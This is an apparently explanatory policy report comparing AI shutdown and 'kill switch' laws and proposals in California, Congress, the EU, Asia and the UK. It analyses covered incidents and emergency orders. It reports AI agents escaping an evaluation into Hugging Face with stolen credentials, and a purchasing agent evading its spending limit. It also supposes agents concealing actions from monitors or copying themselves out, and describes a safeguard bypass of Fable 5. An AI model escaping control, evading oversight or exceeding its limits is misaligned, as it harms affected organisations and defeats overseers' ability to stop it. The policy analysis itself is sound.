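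The objection therefore assumes that the bill covered every copy. That was a reasonable reading of the February draft, at least for models that a developer could not certify as safe. The June versions largely removed the requirement to stop everyone's copies, and the August text removed it altogether, so publishing the weights would no longer have put the developer in breach of the shutdown duty. The Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch", and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* reached the same conclusion about open-weight copies outside the developer's control.

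Li argued that programmers would be reluctant to build on a model that somebody could switch off at any time. That is a fair concern about a model that the developer hosts, which its owner can already withdraw for commercial reasons. For a downloaded model, the concern was mistaken under the August text, which neither gave the developer access to other people's machines nor required it to build such access. Li was writing when the bill still had its less precise July wording.

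A stronger version of the objection applies to other parts of the bill. The final text required developers to take reasonable care that covered models and their derivatives, including derivatives they did not control, did not cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers also had to test for dangerous modifications, and they could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such a harm.

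Suppose two companies each have a model that could help a skilled attacker disable a water system. One offers the model only through its own servers and can plausibly argue that it would detect an attack and cut off the attacker, or shut the model down if that failed. The other wants to publish the weights. After publication, it can't cut off an attacker or shut down the downloaded copies, and the attacker can also train away the model's refusals. The bill would not have required the second company to stop those copies, but its release would be harder to justify because nobody could stop them. A company worried about liability might keep the weights private for that reason alone.

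Supporters of the bill could reply that this is the right result, because a developer ought to think harder before publishing a model that would enable a mass-casualty attack and that no one could withdraw afterwards. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable. A court judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

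The disagreement is mainly about how much catastrophic risk open release adds and who should pay for it. By August the shutdown clause had become a minor part of that dispute, though it was still the easiest part to attack in one sentence. The bill would have affected few releases at first. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on an earlier draft, found no open model near the computing threshold except a large version of Llama 3 that Meta was planning. Opponents worried mostly about later models, and the bill's thresholds, which a state agency could partly change, did not resolve that concern.

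### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message does not mention the shutdown duty and mainly objects to which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticized the bill because it did not take into account whether a system was in use in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

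These objections indirectly affect the shutdown duty, which covered the same models as the rest of the bill. A small model specialized in designing pathogens might have needed no shutdown capability, while a huge model used for writing birthday messages would have needed one. The original performance test would have covered some cheaper models, though probably not narrow ones, but Wiener had removed it in response to complaints that the bill's scope was too uncertain.

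Newsom's alternative was to regulate AI according to its use, which is closer to the EU's approach. Like Article 14, this would do little about agents that escape from a company's own tests. Model size is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can apply it before training ends, as a rule covering tests requires. The veto message does not discuss this trade-off.

### The expert report and SB 53

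On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop its approach to AI safety. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group took no position on particular bills, and the report's main principles include no duty or power to shut down a model.

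In its report, the group reasoned that developers disclosed too little about their safety practices and pre-release tests for legislators to judge which precautions worked. It therefore recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Its model was "trust but verify", in which companies say what they do and others get the means to check. It drew on the history of tobacco companies, which had kept evidence of harm from the public.

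The group said that policymakers should use modeling and simulations as well as evidence of past harm, rather than wait for a disaster. It argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that one would do great damage. It considered training compute thresholds a useful first filter but recommended combining them with other measures for most purposes. This partly supports Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 and partly supports the bill's drafters, who had also combined two measures, though both measured the size of the training run.

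A shutdown duty is compatible with this reasoning. Requiring a company to be able to stop its own model is a fairly modest precaution, and arguably needs less evidence than a ban on releasing the model. The group did not argue this point either way. It recommended that the state collect information and build on it, and the next bill provided for the collection.

Wiener expanded SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January 2025, to follow the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, its protection for whistleblowers and the idea of a published safety document, which the new law calls a frontier AI framework. It dropped the $100 million cost test, and its strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million. It also dropped the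 requirements for a shutdown capability and written conditions for using it, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the annual audits and the duties of computing clusters.

The closest SB 53 comes to a shutdown requirement is that the framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company may include a shutdown procedure there. If it does, it must follow the procedure, because violating its own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation causing harm would have been at least $10 million.

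SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an escape of model weights or unrequested autonomous behavior that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without such harm, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke out of a test and damaged only another company's computers. The developer could also leave the agent running, unless the developer's own framework or another law required otherwise.

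## The AI Kill Switch Act and other duties to keep a shutdown ability

Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the time, neither federal law nor SB 53 contained a shutdown requirement. The bill would require the ability to shut AI systems down and, unlike SB 1047, would also let the government order a shutdown.

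The U.S. House of Representatives text would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. (The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced, so the official print may differ slightly.) It would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian computer networks. Companies would have no shutdown duty until the Secretary imposed one by rule. The Secretary would have 90 days after the bill became law to do so, and would have to revisit the rule every year.

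### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing in the United States. SB 1047 had the same dollar threshold but counted only the computing used to train the model, while the new bill counts the computing used to develop the system, which could include failed runs and experiments. If a company used $70 million of computing for its main training run and $40 million for experiments, its model would have fallen below SB 1047's cost threshold, but its system would probably exceed the new one.

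Unlike SB 1047, the text does not specify when to measure the price of computing. If CISA used current prices and those halved, a system with $150 million worth of computing would count as $75 million, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable.

A company has duties under the bill if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a covered system, or a larger system that incorporates one.
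- It makes the technology available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill exempts companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Rep. Ted Lieu's office described the duty as falling on developers, but the conditions concern operating a system, so they could also apply to a large company that sells access to someone else's model.

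The revenue condition may delay the duty for new systems. For example, a company might release a flagship system in March 2028 and earn $3 billion from it by December. If "such technology" means that system alone, the company had no revenue from it in 2027, so the duty would begin in January 2029, when the company may already be preparing a successor. If the phrase means all of the company's covered systems, an established developer would have the duty from the day of release. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, though a newcomer would still have no duty for some months.

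CISA could resolve both problems, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule every year. It must consider the cost to small businesses, the systems' capabilities, how companies make their weights available, and the need to cover work that could advance national security capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biological weapons. The bill gives the agency far more freedom to change these definitions than SB 1047 gave California's regulators.

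### The abilities a company must keep

The text requires the rule to include four technical abilities. The company must be able to:

- stop inference, so that the system processes no more requests
- end user access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service
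- shut the technology down

Accounts of the bill often list more requirements than its text contains. Anadolu Agency, for example, included reducing a system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities among the abilities that companies would have to maintain. The bill puts those measures in a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" that the Secretary must consider requiring but may leave out. The framework also includes slowing the system down, suspending it, and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

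The choice between the short list and the long one would affect how much of a service a company has to shut down. If a system used by millions of office workers turned out to be able to plant malware whenever it could run code, a company with only the four mandatory abilities could look for the dangerous accounts, but it would have to stop the service for everyone if it couldn't find them all. A company that could also disable a single capability could turn off code execution while people kept using the system to draft letters.

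Falling back to an earlier version is probably the most expensive item. The company has to keep the old version ready to run, with enough computers to take over the traffic, and its customers' software has to work with both versions. The earlier version must also be free of the fault that caused the emergency.

The bill does not specify how quickly any of this must happen, whereas SB 1047 required the ability to shut down "promptly". The bill also requires CISA to publish, within 180 days of enactment, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. If CISA took the full 180 days, companies would get its technical advice three months after the binding rule.

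### Covered incidents

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and the government could issue an order only after one. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it
- conduct of the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
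- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The text's examples of lost control are disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, loosening safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism and gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights.

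Under the federal bill, only unintended conduct must have caused harm to count. SB 53 requires death or bodily injury before a loss of control counts, so the federal bill would cover much earlier warning signs. It might also cover trivial incidents. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent ran on a covered system and opened a second supplier account to get around its spending limit and buy a few hundred dollars of table legs, it would arguably have pursued an unintended goal. Officials would have to use their judgment to leave such cases alone.

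Each of the four kinds of incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is there because companies would test less if they had to report every bad result to the federal government. But the incident that led to the bill began in a test. OpenAI's blog post, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), described an internal evaluation that prompted models to pursue advanced exploitation.

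The test used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one that OpenAI had not released. According to Anadolu Agency, they got out using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

It is unclear whether the government could have issued an order under the bill. The text defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face's servers, which is a good argument for counting the break-in. OpenAI could answer that everything the agents did was part of a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define, and that it had never offered the unreleased model to anyone. Anadolu Agency thought the incident would not necessarily have activated the law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) listed the question as unresolved in late November.

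The sponsors' other example fits even less well. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

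Lieu's office called this an awkward use of an export law and presented the bill as a remedy. But the Secretary could not have issued an order under the bill over a weakness that researchers discovered, because that is not sabotage, concealment, lost control or a mass-casualty event. Requiring companies to be able to suspend particular users would not have helped Anthropic much either, because the bill does not require them to know who their users are.

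### Orders from the Department of Homeland Security

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the bill uses that phrase only in the optional framework for companies. A credible risk alone would not support an order, although some covered incidents, such as concealment, are themselves signs that more serious harm may follow.

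The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident and may require the developer to use any of the four mandatory abilities. If a coding agent used by freight companies started switching off the software that records its actions, that would be concealment even if no cargo had gone missing. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend the accounts in which the agent has administrator rights. If the behavior then appeared in other accounts, a new order could end all inference. An official who ordered a full shutdown first would have to explain why the narrower measure was inadequate.

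The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no access to its servers and no switch of their own. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the weights and telemetry, confirm to the Secretary that it has complied, and notify operators and users, where practicable, of the order and how it may affect them. Investigators can use the preserved records to find out why the system misbehaved. CISA must then verify compliance, and the Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the actions ordered.

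A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and the request is considered denied if there is no decision by then. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's decision first, and courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case.

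The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what a company must show before it may restart the system. A developer that had fixed the fault would have to win in court or persuade the Secretary to lift the order.

### Fines and the 30-day grace period

After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violated the bill, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The amount would depend on factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's record, its good faith and whether it came forward voluntarily. A company that barely meets the revenue condition could owe a full year's revenue from the technology in fines after violating the emergency provisions for 25 days. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so even the highest fine might cost it less than turning its system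 off. The Attorney General could also sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a court order as a business expense.

One clause could weaken these requirements considerably by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown, but a faulty update makes the command fail on a quarter of the servers, and engineers need two weeks to repair it. Read literally, the clause excuses the company, although the system ran for two weeks against a federal order. The drafters probably had late reports and similar slips in mind. They could fix this by excluding emergency orders from the clause.

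### Comparison with SB 1047

| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed in 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act (sponsor's text, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, and companies that fine-tune them above lower thresholds | Companies that operate a system developed with over $100 million of compute, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before |
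| What they must be able to stop | Training, the model, and all derivatives the developer controls | Inference, user access, particular accounts, and the technology as a whole; no mention of training |
| When the duty begins | Before training | After CISA's rule, due within 90 days of enactment, once the company meets the revenue condition |
| Who decides to stop | The developer, under conditions in its own published protocol | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a covered incident |
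| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, 30 percent for later violations | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions |

SB 1047 is the better fit for an escape during testing, while the federal bill is stronger once a product is in use.

### Prospects in Congress

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. If it does not pass by then, it will lapse and Lieu would have to reintroduce it. He would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November.

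Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella thinks he might have to reconsider on AI, where support for legislation crosses party lines. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin puts the Democrats at 250 or more House seats and 56 Senate seats, so if they all voted together they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He sees some unclear signs that kill switches could attract that much support. The law firm Crowell & Moring also notes bipartisan support for kill switches in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but considers the scope and timing of any legislation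 uncertain under divided government.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The result shows that the idea is popular, but not which companies voters want covered or how much disruption they would accept. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that an overused switch could cause disruption and economic harm, since if a model disappeared overnight, the work businesses had built on it could stop.

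Congress will also have to decide whether federal law overrides state rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave state stop requirements in place, and Lieu says he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, its co-sponsor Lori Trahan described a revision that would keep more protective state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

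### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler duty that would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. Before the bill's planned introduction, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on this or two other AI bills.

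Kennedy tried to speed up the bill on 16 September by asking for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only delay action.

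Paul's objection has less force against Lieu and Moran's bill. The bill would impose no duty on a company that makes prescription software unless the company earned $500 million a year from a very large AI system. The company could still lose its software for a while if the software relied on another company's covered system, so doctors would need another way to check prescriptions.

The Senate never voted on the bill itself, so the episode shows only that one senator objected. On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House. ITPro describes it as separate from Kennedy's bill. Kean's bill has no recorded action after its introduction.

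### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Both of those proposals concern the companies that supply AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act would help the organizations whose networks agents run on. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September, according to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). (ITPro gives the date as 15 September.)

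The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to develop guidance on how organizations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents for data theft and for actions beyond their limits, and allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. Such an inventory might have shown the manager the two helpers that the furniture maker's agent had started, so he would not have had to find them himself.

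The guidance would become a requirement only for federal agencies and contractors, who would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Other businesses could ignore it, though many seem to need it. Kiteworks, which sells data security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent had no tested ability to shut down an active agent in real time. The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could expect to sell tools for the job. These commercial interests are no reason to doubt that organizations lose track of their agents, but NIST would need to keep the standards from favoring particular products.

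### Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, became law in April 2025. As introduced, the bill required anyone who deployed an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return the facility to human operators within a reasonable time.

The enacted law omits the shutdown clause. It requires the deployer of a critical AI system in such a facility to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized framework such as NIST's. A careful utility would include a manual fallback in its policy, but the law does not specifically require one. The deployer writes the policy after deploying the system, so it may not discover until then that nobody can run the plant by hand.

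The rest of the act, by contrast, limits government restrictions on people's lawful use of computing resources to those that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. A state official who wanted to order an AI system to stop would have to meet that standard.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's framework act on AI has applied since 22 January 2026. Operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and maintain a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and energy, must provide for human management and supervision. The act does not require a stop function, though a company could hardly meet either set of duties well without some means of stopping its system.

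The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation of the act, but this power would not necessarily cover a system that misbehaved while its operator complied. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a thousandth of what the American bill would allow for a single day of defying an order.

China's legal duties to stop AI services mostly concern content and users. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to stop generating and transmitting illegal content when they discover it, and to restrict, suspend or end service to users who break the law with their product. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct violations or the case is serious. Since March 2022, separate rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies to let users switch off personalized recommendations.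 Providers must be able to cut off outputs and accounts to meet these duties, but the generative AI rules exempt research that does not offer a service to the public, so they would not apply to an agent that escaped from an internal test. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 addresses loss of control, but it is not binding.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no law requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their systems. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which it hosted with South Korea, leading AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. The promise is voluntary and does not cover how to stop a running system.

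Financial trading is the exception. After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept a 2017 EU rule that requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. The rule applies whether or not the algorithm uses AI. It specifies exactly what must stop, which is easier in trading than elsewhere because an unexecuted order sits in a known place and the venue will accept its cancellation. The rule does not require firms to be able to reverse completed trades.

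## Government power to order a shutdown

Neither Congress nor California has yet given officials a general power to order an AI system shut down, though the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security do so after a covered incident. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department made a company switch off its most advanced models by using export controls, which exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

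### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organizations that use it to defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

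The suspension therefore affected many people the order did not cover. Both American and foreign customers lost access to the models, as did the organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. British businesses lost access without warning, which Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* criticizes. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could still move their work to an older one.

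The Commerce Department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules let its Bureau of Industry and Security send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff.

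Rozenshtein found this authority plausible but untested, since nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model before. A model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a request. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the rules to such remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing rules were enough.

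The two sides also disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws.

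Anthropic later repeated the exercise with other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including one from OpenAI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

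*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

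In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models, as well as computing power for testing and research. It presented these commitments as an extension of existing work, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its main product was switched off.

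The Commerce Department wanted to cut off one group of users, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off all of them. The effect of such an order can be only as narrow as the controls the company already has. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality. Such checks would have let Americans keep their access, but everyone would have had to prove their citizenship before using a chatbot, even if no order ever came.

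Nationality was a poor guide to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass and a translator in Lyon who used Fable 5 for contracts posed no threat. The government worried about one type of request, and the measure that ended the dispute blocked that type for all users. If Anthropic had been able to disable a single capability within hours, officials would have had a narrower option that fitted the problem better.

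### What European authorities can order

The EU AI Act expressly empowers authorities to take AI products off the market, but requires more procedure than the Commerce Department followed in June. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities will do most of the enforcing for high-risk systems, under the EU's general product compliance rules. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Withdrawal prevents further sales. A recall also covers systems customers already have and can mean disabling them, so a hospital's diagnostic tool would keep working after a withdrawal but not after a recall.

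If the company does not act in time, the authority can ban or restrict the system. It can also demand action on a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. Authorities cannot enforce the high-risk duties until those duties apply, which will be December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission is responsible for general-purpose models and acts through its AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The provision applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

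The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Oddly, Article 93 does not attach the same condition to withdrawal or recall, which are harsher. It requires only that these requests be "necessary and appropriate", although the general EU principle of proportionality would also limit the Commission.

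The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers measures that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The provider normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

Under these rules, a dispute like the one over Fable 5 would probably have begun with tests and a discussion of the results. This process suits a model with a weak safeguard better than one that is attacking a bank. The Commission can skip the hearing in urgent cases, but the Act sets no separate emergency procedure for general-purpose models. Article 93 is also limited to the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in Texas, and its agents could still reach computers in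 Frankfurt.

The Commission also has to learn of an incident before it can respond. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI blames this at least partly on uncertainty about which incidents the Act requires companies to report.

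### California's proposed emergency orders

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked for advice on whether the law should require a kill switch and whether one would be technically feasible and effective, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order did not itself require one. The Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services had until 16 November to reply. They also had to consider making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. The deadline left room for a special session of the legislature, which Newsom had floated the day before the order, according to CalMatters.

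Five days later Newsom named four advisers, whom Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduces:

- Jason Goldman, who worked on products at Google and Twitter and later became the White House's first chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and the design of AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University
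- Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study, who was acting head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the U.S. AI Safety Institute

The Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with the emergency office and outside experts. The report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately if there is sufficient evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, based on Anadolu Agency's coverage, dates the report to 16 November, two days before Newsom presented it.

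An order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey until a judge intervened. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that eliminate the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

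UA.News reports the evidence standard as "compelling", while another outlet carrying the same agency's story reports it as "credible". The difference could affect how soon the state can act. Suppose a researcher at a developer tells the state that a model has copied itself to an outside server, and the company denies it. A detailed statement from someone in a position to know is probably credible evidence, but it is hardly compelling until somebody finds the copy, and by then the model may have made more.

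It is also unclear whether the state would first have to ask the company to act. CalMatters describes the power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The governor's announcement, as Random Lengths News printed it, mentions only "an immediate shutdown in an emergency". If refusal is a condition, a company that says it is working on the problem has not refused, so legislators would need to say how long it has to fix it.

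The rule on least restrictive measures could require a full shutdown even when a narrower measure would be better. Suppose officials believe there is a 5 percent chance per day that a model will enable an attack costing $10 billion, an expected loss of $500 million a day. A full shutdown would end that risk but cost customers $300 million a day. Disabling the model's ability to run code would cost them only $40 million a day and cut the chance of an attack to 1 percent, for a total expected cost of $140 million a day. But because this would reduce the threat without eliminating it, a strict reading of the rule would require the full shutdown. Legislators could avoid this by letting officials weigh the remaining risk against the cost of removing it.

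The investigation after a shutdown order would show whether the order had been justified and might discourage careless ones. Its findings would be more convincing if the investigators had no part in the decision. The Office of Emergency Services would lack that independence if it both issued and reviewed orders.

The report also proposes that companies prove they can shut their models down, and that they report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Faster reports would give officials more to act on, though an agent can do a lot of damage in 48 hours.

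None of this is law yet. Anthropic welcomed the report through its chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state's 2025 expert group before joining the company. In his reaction as CalMatters reported it, he discussed matters such as independent evaluation and did not mention shutdown orders.

### Companies that refuse or delay

The main reason to give officials this power is that a company may not stop when it should. Stopping costs the developer money, while other people bear much of the harm if it continues. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes a dilemma in which a state that controls the switch gains great power over private companies, but if developers control it, the last safeguard is left to firms racing each other to build more powerful models. Senator Kennedy's bill accepts the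 second risk by leaving the decision to the companies.

The June dispute provides some support for government orders. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which fits Sacks's account. Once the request became an order, the company complied within hours, though it publicly disagreed. Anthropic had a lot to lose by withdrawing the model on request, because investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and it was preparing to go public.

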